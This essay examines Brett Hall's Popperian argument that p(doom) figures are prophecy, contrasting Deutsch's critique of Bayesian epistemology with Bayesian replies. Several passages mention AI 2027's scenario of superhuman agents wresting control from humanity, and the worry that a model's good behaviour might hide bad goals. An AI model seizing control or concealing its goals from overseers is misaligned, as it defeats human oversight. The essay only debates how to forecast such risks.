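# Brett Hall's argument that probabilities of AI doom are prophecy, not prediction

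## Who Brett Hall is and what he objects to

Brett Hall is an Australian writer and podcaster who argues against forecasts that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. People who work on AI often give these forecasts as a single number they call p(doom). It is a person's credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Hall regards these forecasts as prophecy because what happens to humanity will depend on ideas nobody has had yet. He also rejects the view of reasoning behind p(doom), in which a sensible person holds each belief to some degree and adjusts that degree as evidence comes in.

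Both of Hall's objections go back to the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and to David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing. Deutsch made his own case in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker about which predictions anyone can legitimately make. In the notes to one of his episodes on AI, Hall credits Deutsch with "many of the arguments" and claims only the errors as his own.

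Hall set out to be an astronomer. He told the investor Naval Ravikant, in a conversation published as *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 1* (Naval, 2021), that he picked up Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) in a bookstore and found that its first chapter put into words what he wanted from his studies. The show notes of his podcast, ToKCast, list undergraduate qualifications in physics and the philosophy of science, and in science and mathematics teaching. His postgraduate qualifications are in astronomy and astrophysics, mathematics, and the teaching of English. He lists none in computer science, but that matters less than it might because his argument is about what anyone, expert or not, can know in advance.

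Hall's podcast, ToKCast (short for "Theory of Knowledge-Cast"), had reached 262 episodes by May 2026. He mainly uses it to go through Deutsch's books chapter by chapter, reading excerpts aloud and explaining them at length. The chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* on the nature of mathematics took up four episodes in 2023 and 2024. Other episodes cover Popper's essays or Australian politics. Hall and Naval also interviewed Deutsch in *The Deutsch Files I*.

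Hall is an "Ambassador" of the Conjecture Institute, an organisation that supports research in physics and epistemology, publishes books and makes films. Its press accepted his book *The Farthest Reaches*, which he released as an audiobook in November 2025. The book is about explanatory universality, Deutsch's idea that people can understand anything that can be understood. Hall applies it to education, psychology, immigration and, in one chapter, artificial intelligence.

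### Where he has made the case

Hall's statements on prediction, Bayesianism and AI run over five years, most of them on his own podcast:

- **July 2021:** the conversation with Naval, which covers the growth of knowledge and the limits of Bayesian reasoning. AI comes up only briefly, and Naval is the one who raises it.
- **24 February 2023:** a tweet recommending an article by Tom Howard, "AGI Doomers, Not AGI, Will Doom Us All".
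- **12 September 2023:** "Bayesianism", an episode of more than an hour and a half that separates four things people call by that name.
- **21 May 2024:** "Variations on a Conjecture", on how evolution and human thought each create knowledge, and on the urge to know the future.
- **16 to 29 May 2025:** a five-part reaction to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues for the arrival of superhuman AI.
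- **13 October 2025:** *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025), the extended version of a conference talk, which Hall offered as a supplement to his interview on Liron Shapira's show *Doom Debates*.
- **11 December 2025:** "OK Doomer!", a half-hour talk to trainee surgeons in Sydney, in which he summarised his recent points about AI and pessimism.
- **14 January 2026:** an episode on three papers that describe language models in Bayesian terms. Its first half goes over his views on induction and Bayesianism again.

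By May 2026 he was back with *The Fabric of Reality*.

### The argument in steps

The tweet puts his thesis most compactly. In it Hall (2023) defined prophecy as "the attempt to predict the inherently unpredictable growth of knowledge", and called "AGI Doomerism" a particularly egregious example. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) The tweet mentions no probabilities, so the step from there to p(doom) has to draw on his other remarks. Assembled from them, the argument runs like this:

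1. What becomes of humanity depends on the knowledge that people go on to create.
2. Nobody can predict what that knowledge will be.
3. Whether AI destroys humanity depends on it too, so a forecast that it will is prophecy.
4. Putting a probability on a prophecy does not improve it, because rational thinking does not consist of adjusting degrees of belief.
5. So a figure for p(doom) says nothing meaningful about whether AI will destroy humanity.

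Hall made the first two claims to Naval in almost these terms. He said that future knowledge will shape the planet and eventually the galaxy, just as gravity pulls a galaxy into its shape. He also said that the laws of physics alone cannot explain why Manhattan looks as it does, because the explanation has to mention people and what they knew. "It's impossible to predict the future growth of knowledge," he went on, because creating knowledge brings into existence something that was not there before. Naval added the logical point that "if you could predict it, you would have invented it already". A longer version appears in *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a reader of Deutsch who borrows many examples from Hall's *AI 2027* series. The post credits Popper with the reasoning that tomorrow's discoveries depend on tomorrow's guesses,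 and that anyone who could work out those guesses today would already have them.

The third claim comes from the tweet. The fourth summarizes what Hall has said about Bayesianism in several places. The fifth is what follows for p(doom) if the other four are true, and is not a quotation.

Hall's argument needs both steps 1 to 3 and step 4. A forecaster can accept from steps 1 to 3 that nobody can know what people will discover and still answer "10%", on the grounds that a probability is what one uses when one does not know. Only step 4 rules that answer out. But step 4 does not rule out an argument without numbers, for example that a machine much cleverer than us, with goals unlike ours, would end up in control. That argument is an explanation, and people can criticise it like any other. To dismiss it as prophecy, Hall has to show that it depends on knowledge nobody has.

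### Credences and Bayes' theorem

Credences are what step 4 is about. A person who is sure that a statement is true has a credence of 1 in it, a person who is sure that it is false has a credence of 0, and someone who thinks a tossed coin is as likely to land heads as tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Bayesianism, as Metcalf (2022) defines it in *Bayesianism*, holds that probabilities can represent degrees of belief, and that we can judge how rational those degrees are by checking whether they follow certain rules. The rule for learning from evidence is Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it reads:

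P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence arrives. P(H given E) is the posterior, the credence afterwards. Take a hypothesis with a prior of 1%, and evidence that is 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 10% likely if it is false:

0.9 × 0.01 ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.108 ≈ 0.083

The credence rises from 1% to about 8.3%, a much smaller jump than many people expect. Among 1,000 such hypotheses, 10 are true, and the evidence appears for 9 of them. It also appears for 99 of the 990 false ones. The hypothesis is therefore true in only 9 of the 108 cases with the evidence. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the credence to 45%.

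The result depends heavily on the prior. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* uses a disease that 20% of the screened patients have, with a test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result then means a 43% chance of disease. This is higher than the probability in the first example, even though the test is weaker evidence, because the prior is higher. The medical prior is justified because somebody counted earlier patients, but there is no such count for planets that built superhuman AI.

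Hall does not object to Bayesian arithmetic. When Naval brought up the Monty Hall puzzle (a game show host opens a losing door, and the contestant does better to switch), Hall called it "the uncontroversial use of Bayesianism" and described the method as a very powerful tool, which medical researchers use to compare drugs. He said the controversy begins when people treat Bayesianism as the way to come up with explanations or judge between them. He is objecting to Bayesian epistemology, the view that a rational thinker's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and change with evidence by Bayes' theorem.

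Hall told Naval that all probability is subjective, and many Bayesians would agree. In his view, a person gives each face of a die a one-in-six chance because they don't know how it will land, not because the outcome is undetermined. Since he thinks even dice probabilities are subjective, that can't be his only objection to p(doom).

### What p(doom) is for

The term p(doom) began as shorthand among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a largely online movement whose members like to put their beliefs in numbers. According to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*, it became more widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers. A survey that year asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would lead to human extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within 100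 years. Some people who quote a p(doom) mean extinction only, and some set no time limit, so comparing two people's numbers may not show whether they disagree.

People state the number anyway, for fairly practical reasons. Worried and unworried people can both say "AI could be dangerous," but giving figures shows how far they disagree. The figure also matters for deciding what to do. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths and a 10% chance to 800 million, and a government might reasonably spend very different sums on the two.

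People often distrust estimates of the probability of AI doom because they vary so widely, but steps 1 to 5 of Hall's argument would apply even if every researcher gave the same number. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the mean among surveyed researchers as about 14%, with individual answers running from zero to near certainty. The essay compares them to cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the risk of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%. The comparison does suggest that the researchers have no common method. But cardiologists could correct one another from the records of thousands of earlier patients. AI researchers have no such records, so their disagreement reflects less badly on them than it would on cardiologists.

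### Critical rationalism and "hard to vary"

Hall would replace credences with critical rationalism, Popper's view that knowledge grows by guessing and criticism, and that evidence never justifies a theory or makes it probable. People guess at an answer to a problem, look for what is wrong with it, and keep it for as long as it survives. A single black swan refutes the theory that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. "All knowledge is conjectural," Hall told Naval, and he included mathematics. His example of criticism at its best was the astronomer Arthur Eddington's eclipse observation, which tested Einstein's theory of gravity against Newton's. As Hall tells it, the bending of starlight ruled out Newton's theory and not Einstein's, but it didn't show that Einstein's is true. He also said, as simpler accounts of Popper do not, that when a theory has no rival, a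 result that contradicts it is more likely to mean a faulty experiment than a false theory.

Surviving tests is not enough, though, because bad theories can be testable too. Hall takes an example from *The Fabric of Reality*, the claim that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. This is testable but not worth testing, because it comes with no explanation of how grass would cure a cold. If the cure fails, its proponent can simply raise the dose to 1.1 kilograms. Deutsch therefore asks for explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change their details without spoiling what they explain. In the conversation, Naval mostly set this out, using Deutsch's example of the seasons. A Greek myth attributed them to the comings and goings of the goddess Persephone, but another goddess would have explained them equally well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis tilts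 by about 23 degrees. Changing the angle would make the theory give the wrong length of day for every latitude. By this standard, a bare p(doom) looks more like the grass cure, because 10% could become 20% without spoiling any explanation, unless one exists that fixes the figure.

"Only once we have the explanation can we make the prediction," Hall told Naval's listeners. He asked them to imagine heating a beaker of water whose temperature rises by 10°C a minute. An inductivist, "or even a Bayesian reasoner", who knew nothing about boiling would, he said, extrapolate the trend and expect the water to pass 1,000°C within two hours. The temperature actually stops rising at about 100°C, which no number of earlier readings would have revealed. This is a little unfair to Bayesians, who can give some credence to the hypothesis that the temperature will level off. But someone has to think of that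 hypothesis first, and Bayes' theorem does not supply it.

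## Prediction, prophecy and the growth of knowledge

Popper distinguished prediction from prophecy by examining eclipse forecasts, where science seems most like fortune-telling. Astronomers can give the day and minute of an eclipse years ahead, and many thinkers have hoped that a science of society would one day forecast wars and revolutions in the same way. In "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", a lecture included in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper argued that these thinkers had misunderstood how astronomers predict eclipses.

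Most scientific predictions are conditional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper gave them the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place", while an unconditional prophecy states only that Y will happen. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse without an "if" because they have already checked the condition. They use the laws of motion to work out what follows if the Sun, Earth and Moon are in certain positions and nothing disturbs them, and they confirm by observation that this is the case. Over long periods this works only for systems that are, in Popper's words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system qualifies because empty space separates it from other stars and its motions repeat. Human society changes constantly and does not repeat itself, so Popper thought that being able to predict eclipses gave no reason to expect that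 we could predict revolutions.

Popper was criticising historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, as Marx thought capitalism must give way to socialism. He said historicists mistake trends for laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper accepts that some trends have explanations but complains that historicists forget the conditions. The same complaint applies to anyone who extends a chart of AI progress without explaining what has driven that progress (chips, money, research ideas) and why it should continue. Popper had no objection to someone who gives such an explanation.

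### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Popper later decided that he could do more than call historicism a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he offered a refutation, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out in five steps. In slightly different words, they are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
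2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Few people would dispute step 1. Popper thought that even someone who regards ideas as by-products of economic conditions has to accept it. The argument depends mainly on step 2, which he called "convincing in itself", since "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof. His proof appeared in *The Open Universe* (1982). It concludes that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. This is a stricter form of the point Naval made to Hall.

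This result applies only to predicting one's own future knowledge. A teacher can often foresee what a pupil is about to discover. But humanity as a whole has no teacher, so Popper extended the conclusion to whole societies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict what it will come to know.

He also said that the argument still allows economists to test a theory by predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions. It rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

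In an exchange on Twitter in late 2023, Hall made the much broader claim that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani, a fellow Popperian, replied in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that people predict each other constantly. He expects his landlord, for example, to be upset if he stops paying rent. He also pointed out that Popper had listed social laws he thought economists might discuss and test, such as that no country can have full employment without inflation. Masrani's main contrast was between two forecasts in the writings of Javier Milei, then about to become president of Argentina. Milei had forecast that if Argentina lifted its currency controls without a surge of confidence, inflation would be about 150% in a good case and 450% in a bad one. He had also forecast an economic "singularity", with no date. Masrani regards only the singularity as the kind of claim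 that Popper's proof rules out.

Masrani is right about Popper. He is less convincing when he argues that if all predictions about people had to be wrong, a forecaster could be right by reversing each one. A prophet can be right by luck, and Hall needs to show only that the prophet had no way of knowing. Hall's argument about AI doom also doesn't need to cover all predictions about people, because humanity's survival depends on future knowledge far more than a landlord's mood does.

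### Deutsch, Rees and Russian roulette

Popper's preface is about predicting what will happen. In the ninth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch extended the argument to forecasts that give only odds. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* (2003) gave civilisation a 50% chance of surviving to 2100. Rees worried about engineered germs, laboratory accidents and other products of new knowledge. He argued that none of them had to be likely on its own, because progress keeps adding new dangers and a single disaster is enough. He compared this to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, a player survives four turns with probability (5/6)⁴, or about 48%.

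Deutsch replied that nothing the player thinks or learns affects the revolver, so we can work out from its construction what can happen and how likely each outcome is. In contrast, the survival of civilisation depends on ideas people haven't had yet, including defences against the weapons Rees feared. Deutsch therefore held that we don't know the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. In a passage that Zender quotes, he wrote that "no good explanation can predict the outcome, or the probability of an outcome," when new knowledge will significantly affect it. Deutsch reserves "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations and calls other claims about the future prophecy. Popper used "prophecy" even for predictions of eclipses, whereas Hall always uses it as a criticism, which is closer to Deutsch's usage.

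Speaking to Walker, Deutsch made the same objection to Nick Bostrom's image of humanity drawing technologies from an urn until it pulls out a black ball that destroys it. Deutsch said that each harmless ball also reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge makes us more resilient. He objected just as firmly to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe within a century, which already accounts for our likely responses.

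Hall allows some exceptions. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they have a good explanation of how such rocks move. They can also predict the orbit of Mars, although people might one day decide to shift it. Deutsch thinks we can't know in advance which parts of the future human knowledge will affect, but our best explanations suggest that people are unlikely to interfere with Mars and certain to interfere with the atmosphere. By that reasoning, the fate of humanity under advanced AI is much more like the future of the atmosphere than the orbit of Mars.

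### Hall on AI 2027 and on Yudkowsky and Soares

Others had applied this argument to AI before Hall. *Notes on "Superintelligence" by Nick Bostrom* (2016) dismissed the opening chapter of Bostrom's book on superhuman AI as a "prophecy of accelerating progress", and referred readers to the same chapter of Deutsch and the same book by Popper. Hall made the argument at much greater length. ToKCast lists five episodes by him on *AI 2027*, which last three and a half hours in total and also cover a podcast interview with two of the scenario's authors. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* summarizes the result as superhuman agents that can wrest control from humanity.

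The Effective Altruism Forum post that borrows from the series states the objection most plainly. Its writer complains that *AI 2027* treats the creation of knowledge as a trend that can be extended. He thinks conceding that only the dates might be wrong does not help, because it still assumes that the events are bound to happen.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, described its purpose differently on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as so much detail allowed, and thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when any particular one is unlikely. A Popperian ought to have some sympathy for that, since a detailed guess is easy to refute. Mises Wire notes a comparable defence of Marx, whose defenders deny that he made unconditional predictions. But Lifland also said that the overall timeline was close to the lead author's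 median when they began writing, so at least the dates were a forecast.

Hall's talk of October 2025 spends about eight minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and then turns to "Prophecy, Inevitability, Induction and Bayesianism". Hall objects in his notes that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and *AI 2027* assume that an AI will create knowledge by Bayesian reasoning. He makes the same complaint about the "accelerationists", who want AI built faster.

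*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to call prophecy than it looks, because its title is a conditional prediction of just the form Popper described. The book narrows the condition further, to a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods and understanding. It claims that everyone dies if one is built before anyone discovers how to do it safely, not that nobody ever will. That sets aside most of the future knowledge that Hall's argument relies on. A Popperian can answer that the machine would have new ideas of its own, perhaps moral ones, and that nobody can know those in advance either. Yudkowsky has long replied that you can be sure a grandmaster will beat you at chess without being able to predict a single move.

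### Predicting a discovery without knowing what it is

The chess example exposes an ambiguity in Popper's second step. The fact that nobody can state a discovery before making it does not mean that nobody can estimate when it will come or what it will do. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells had a scientist learn to release atomic energy in 1933. The discovery of nuclear fission came in 1938, and Wells had no idea how it would work. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, forecast the next five years of AI. According to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), he got most of it right, though he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022.

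Deutsch admires forecasts of this sort. He told Walker how impressed he was by *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book in which Andrei Amalrik argued that it would not. Deutsch said that Amalrik had given "explanatory arguments" and was only five years out, though the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, seven years after 1984. Amalrik expected a war with China to bring about the collapse, and no such war came. So Deutsch is willing to praise a forecast of a whole society's fate by a given date, even one whose explanation was partly wrong.

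Popperians reply that the effects of a discovery are hard to foresee even for someone who knows the discovery is coming. Deutsch's example is a forecaster in 1900 who learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. He would conclude that people will soon need much less coal and oil, and that carbon dioxide will not build up in the air. He would be wrong, because he could not know that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy. This is a good reason to distrust long chains of consequences but a weaker reason to reject a short one, and the dispute over AI is partly about how long the chain from superhuman AI to disaster is.

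A commenter on the forum post objected that the existence of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, refutes the claim that such forecasting is impossible. Someone replied that no superforecaster has ever predicted the content of a scientific discovery. That is true, but estimating the probability of AI doom doesn't require predicting the content of a discovery.

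### Extinct or not extinct

Deutsch's remark that we don't know the possible outcomes is true of outcomes described in detail. Nobody in 1900 could have listed the internet among the things that might happen. But "humanity is extinct by 2100" and "humanity is not extinct by 2100" cover every possibility, and ideas nobody has had yet can only affect which of the two comes true.

So a forecaster can list the outcomes, and their probabilities must add up to 1. A Popperian can accept this and point out how little it provides, because 1% and 99% add up to 1, and so do 60% and 40%. To work out the split properly, one would have to go through each course that knowledge might take, K₁, K₂ and so on:

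P(extinct) = P(extinct given K₁) × P(K₁) + P(extinct given K₂) × P(K₂) + …

Nobody can write out that list. The forecaster can group everything unforeseen under a last entry called "something else", but then has to put numbers on that entry too, with no explanation to derive them from. We can calculate the revolver's one-in-six chance because we know it has six chambers and one bullet.

Deutsch's own asteroid example weakens this reply. Whether an asteroid hits us in the next thousand years also depends on knowledge nobody has yet, because people may learn to deflect it, and he told Walker that we should be developing that technology faster. The probability he accepts must therefore be the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. A forecaster could likewise offer a probability of AI disaster, assuming that nobody learns more about controlling AI than we know now. Popper's argument would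 not apply to that probability. The forecaster would still have nothing as good as celestial mechanics to calculate it from, but that objection is about the current state of our explanations, which might improve.

A Bayesian will reply that a credence doesn't need to be based on a theory like celestial mechanics. Deutsch's case against credences addresses that reply.

### Optimism as prophecy

If future knowledge can't be predicted, optimistic forecasts that depend on it are prophecy too. Walker put this to Deutsch, reminding him of a page in *The Beginning of Infinity* about people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch immediately conceded the point. If he had written that humans will solve a problem within some number of years, he said, "then that is a prophecy and I shouldn't have put it that way". He would still defend the claim that nothing in known biology or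 physics limits the human lifespan. He expects the problem to be soluble, which is different from expecting that people will solve it.

At least one of his admirers is less careful. The writer of the forum post, who says he is following Deutsch and Hall, writes that AI will go on improving, augment human problem-solving and "not cause long term unemployment", and that the future will probably be richer, healthier and safer. All of this depends on what people invent and decide, so it is prophecy by the standard he applies to *AI 2027*.

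Deutsch's more modest claim holds up, but it supports the other side equally well. As far as anyone knows, no law of physics prevents people from making advanced AI safe or from failing to do so in time. One commenter concluded that if prediction is impossible, nobody can be confident that superintelligent AI won't kill everyone, so people should treat it as dangerous.

Deutsch answers that kind of caution by arguing that slowing down has its own dangers. He told Walker that earlier civilisations died because they lacked a little more knowledge, about hygiene or irrigation for instance, and that none ever died from creating too much science. This is a serious argument about policy, but the claim about civilisations extrapolates from the past, which is the kind of reasoning Deutsch rejects in others. (He introduced it as a point that holds even by Bayesian standards.) The history is also weak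 evidence about a technology that no earlier civilisation had. His better reason is the underlying explanation that general knowledge protects people against dangers they have not yet met. Someone who fears AI can accept that and still ask which knowledge should come first.

### The AI proofs of late 2026

The forum post's writer claims that language models "remix what exists in their training corpus", do not originate explanatory theories, and will not become creative until someone understands how minds create. Events could test this claim. Hall took up a related question in an August 2025 episode, "Deep learning is not 'inductive'". The episode's notes on ToKCast include the question of whether the best chatbots are discovering new physics or any other new science.

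In the autumn of 2026 AI systems settled several famous open problems, with results that no training corpus contained because nobody had found them before. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In early November a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers. On 4 December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*).

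If "remix" is stretched to cover a new proof put together from old techniques, it also covers most of mathematics, because human mathematicians build on earlier work too. The Yang–Mills result did rest on some earlier human work. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), the outside experts who examined the result in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said that OpenAI had not properly credited that work.

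A better question is whether a proof is an explanation. In the chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* on the nature of mathematics, Deutsch says that mathematicians seek explanation rather than certainty. A proof that a computer has checked line by line may provide certainty without showing anyone why the theorem is true. Some of the autumn's results also provide understanding. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof of his conjecture and understood it. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. An algorithm together with the reason it works is very hard to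 vary, since most changes to it would spoil the result, so it seems to meet Deutsch's standard for an explanation.

Hall's position still has some support. None of these results is a new theory of the physical world like Darwin's or Einstein's, and it was mostly people who had chosen the problems, in some cases generations ago. The second point matters a lot to the forum post's writer, who thinks the best human ideas come from curiosity about problems a person has chosen. In his October 2025 talk, Hall discusses a test for AGI from Deutsch and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A few weeks earlier, Altman had asked Deutsch whether a model that worked out quantum gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so, would convince him that it was an AGI, and Deutsch agreed that it would. No model has done that. But the claim that no AI has yet produced a theory like Einstein's is much weaker than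 the claim that language models only remix, and it gives much less reason to expect that they will remain tools.

The argument from the growth of knowledge does not depend on the claim about remixing. If machines can have new ideas, Popper's second step applies to their ideas as well as ours, and there will be more ideas that no one can foresee. That makes it harder to defend either a precise forecast of doom or an assurance that doom will not happen.

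## Why Deutsch and Hall reject degrees of belief

Deutsch and Hall object to a forecaster saying "10%" even if the forecaster means it only as a measure of ignorance. But neither rejects everything called Bayesianism, and Hall has listed what the word covers.

### Hall's four kinds of Bayesianism

In *Ep 198* of his podcast, ToKCast, Hall distinguished four "species": Bayes' theorem, Bayesian statistics, Bayesian reasoning and Bayesian epistemology. He accepts the theorem as mathematics and the statistics as a tool, which he praised to Naval for comparing drugs. He objects to Bayesian reasoning when people recommend it as a general way to think. In *Ep 128* (2022), he criticised the chapter on it in Steven Pinker's *Rationality*, calling it the mainstream's "prescription" for how people should think. He contrasted this with Popper's "description" of how people actually create knowledge. He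 rejects Bayesian epistemology outright, and in his notes he puts the word "Epistemology" in quotation marks.

Deutsch makes much the same distinction. He gave Walker the example of discovering that your milkman was born in the same small village as you. If you work out the odds carelessly, the coincidence looks so unlikely that you may conclude he is stalking you. Deutsch accepts Bayesianism if it means using conditional probabilities correctly to avoid such errors, but he says Bayesian epistemology "is just the name of a mistake".

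Rejecting degrees of belief is a minority position among philosophers of science. Norton (2011) described the Bayesian theory of confirmation as the leading account of how evidence supports hypotheses, though he warned that its success was recent compared with the 350-year history of probability.

### Deutsch's "simple refutation"

Deutsch's shortest attack fits on a single page. Deutsch, in *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, takes his opponents to hold two things:

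1. Science aims, or should aim, to increase our credence in true theories.
2. A rational thinker's credences obey the rules of probability.

Let T be the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. T explains why the sun shines. Its negation explains nothing, because it doesn't say what does power the sun. Suppose science tries to maximise some quantity, and T has an amount q of it. If q were a probability, the negation would have 1 − q. A T with 0.3 would then score worse than its negation, which would get 0.7. Deutsch says the negation should get zero, so whatever science maximises cannot be a probability.

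He then considers two theories that contradict each other, such as quantum theory and general relativity. The probability that both are true is therefore zero. Yet a physicist who knows both understands far more than one who knows neither. Satellite navigation depends on both, since it uses atomic clocks and corrects them for relativity.

Like Popper, Deutsch also expects better theories to eventually replace all our best theories of fundamental physics. Anyone who expects that should believe each theory's negation. But our deepest knowledge of physics is in the false theories, not in their true negations. Deutsch concludes that the aim of science is to create explanatory power.

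This shows that a probable statement may be worth very little, and a Bayesian can accept that. "Either it will rain tomorrow or it won't" deserves a credence of 1 but is useless. A credence is supposed to measure how likely a statement is to be true, not how much it explains or whether it deserves a physicist's time. So a Bayesian can drop the first of the two claims and keep the second. People who quote P(doom) need only the second, because they want to know whether the disaster will happen and aren't using the statement to explain anything.

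Quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, but Bayesians can still give a high credence to both "quantum theory is approximately correct for atoms" and "general relativity is approximately correct for planets", because those two statements are compatible. A follower of Deutsch may object that this replaces an explanation with a list of reliable predictions. That is a fair objection to some versions of the reply, but some statements that leave room for error are still explanations, such as "most of the sun's heat comes from fusion".

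### What Deutsch puts in place of credences

If theories do not earn credence, scientists need some other way to choose between them. Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, offers one that uses no probabilities. He counts an explanation as bad to the extent that:

- it seems not to account for what it is meant to explain;
- it seems to conflict with other good explanations; or
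- someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

Most theories fail on these grounds before anyone tests them in a laboratory. If an experiment contradicts a surviving theory, the theory becomes "problematic", but scientists should treat it as refuted only when a good rival explains the new result and everything the old theory explained. This fits Hall's remark to Naval that when a theory has no rival, a surprising result more often means the experiment was faulty. Results that agree with a theory give it no support. Deutsch thinks scientists never even "accept" a theory, beyond proposing it and failing to find a better one.

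Deutsch still needs a concept of expectation, which he defines without numbers. A theory leads us to expect a result if the result's absence would make the theory more problematic. Astronomers expect an eclipse in this sense, because a missing eclipse would be a serious problem for celestial mechanics. Deutsch applies "expect" only to physical events. He says we should not expect quantum theory or relativity to be true, but that we are right to expect the experiments people now propose to turn out as the two theories predict. A Bayesian would describe this expectation as high credence in the predictions.

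Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, made two relevant objections to this paper. The first is that Bayesians can do everything Popperians can. If a theory gives a result zero probability and the result occurs, Bayes' theorem reduces the theory's credence to zero, which is Popper's refutation. Bayesians can also say that weaker evidence counts somewhat for or against a theory, whereas a Popperian cannot say that anyone should believe a theory to any degree. Bradley thinks this addition "can only add to the power of the theory".

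But a longer list of claims is better only if the added claims are true, and Deutsch disputes that theories have credences. Bradley does identify a real weakness in the Popperian view, though. A Popperian cannot consistently say that a theory that has survived fifty severe tests is more likely to be right than one that has survived only one.

Bradley's second objection is that Deutsch's definitions are circular. Deutsch's paper defends the many-worlds version of quantum theory, in which every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. He compares two imaginary theories. One predicts a particular result, and the other implies only that every possible result will happen somewhere. If experimenters keep seeing the particular result, Deutsch says, the second theory has a problem because it does not account for what they saw. Bradley asks why not, since the theory implied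 the result would happen. He traces "expected" back to "problematic", then to "bad explanation", and then to "seems not to account for", where he finds no further answer.

The circle is a bigger problem for the many-worlds theory than for everyday science, where people usually agree on whether a theory accounts for an eclipse. Others also find Deutsch's standard loose. The physicist Sean Carroll, who favours the Bayesian side, invited him onto his podcast. In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, Carroll called the idea of a best explanation "a little bit fuzzy", while granting that it resembles what scientists actually do. The podcast The Theory of Anything, which is sympathetic to Deutsch, spent an episode criticising "easy to varyness" as a test. Its next episode discussed a stricter rule from Popper, that you may repair a theory only by making it more testable. Deutsch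 writes that his paper does not need precise criteria.

AI risk requires more judgement about whether an explanation is good than most subjects do. One argument is that a machine much cleverer than us, with goals unlike ours, would end up in control. This is hard to vary in one way, since the conclusion no longer follows if the machine shares our goals. But someone who fears AI may treat a model's bad behaviour as a warning and also suspect that its good behaviour hides bad goals, so the argument seems to fit whatever the model does. Two honest Popperians could disagree about whether it is a good explanation, just as two Bayesians can disagree about a prior. The Popperian approach does have an advantage, because critics must say what they think is wrong with the argument, and its defenders can then respond.

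### Theories and events

The sun example works because a theory explains something and its negation does not. "Humanity will be extinct by 2100" is a claim about an event, and neither it nor its negation explains anything. Giving them probabilities q and 1 − q therefore does not produce the absurdity that Deutsch found with the sun. There is also no value in believing both that humanity will be extinct and that it won't. So Deutsch's refutation does not apply to p(doom), even if it is right about theories.

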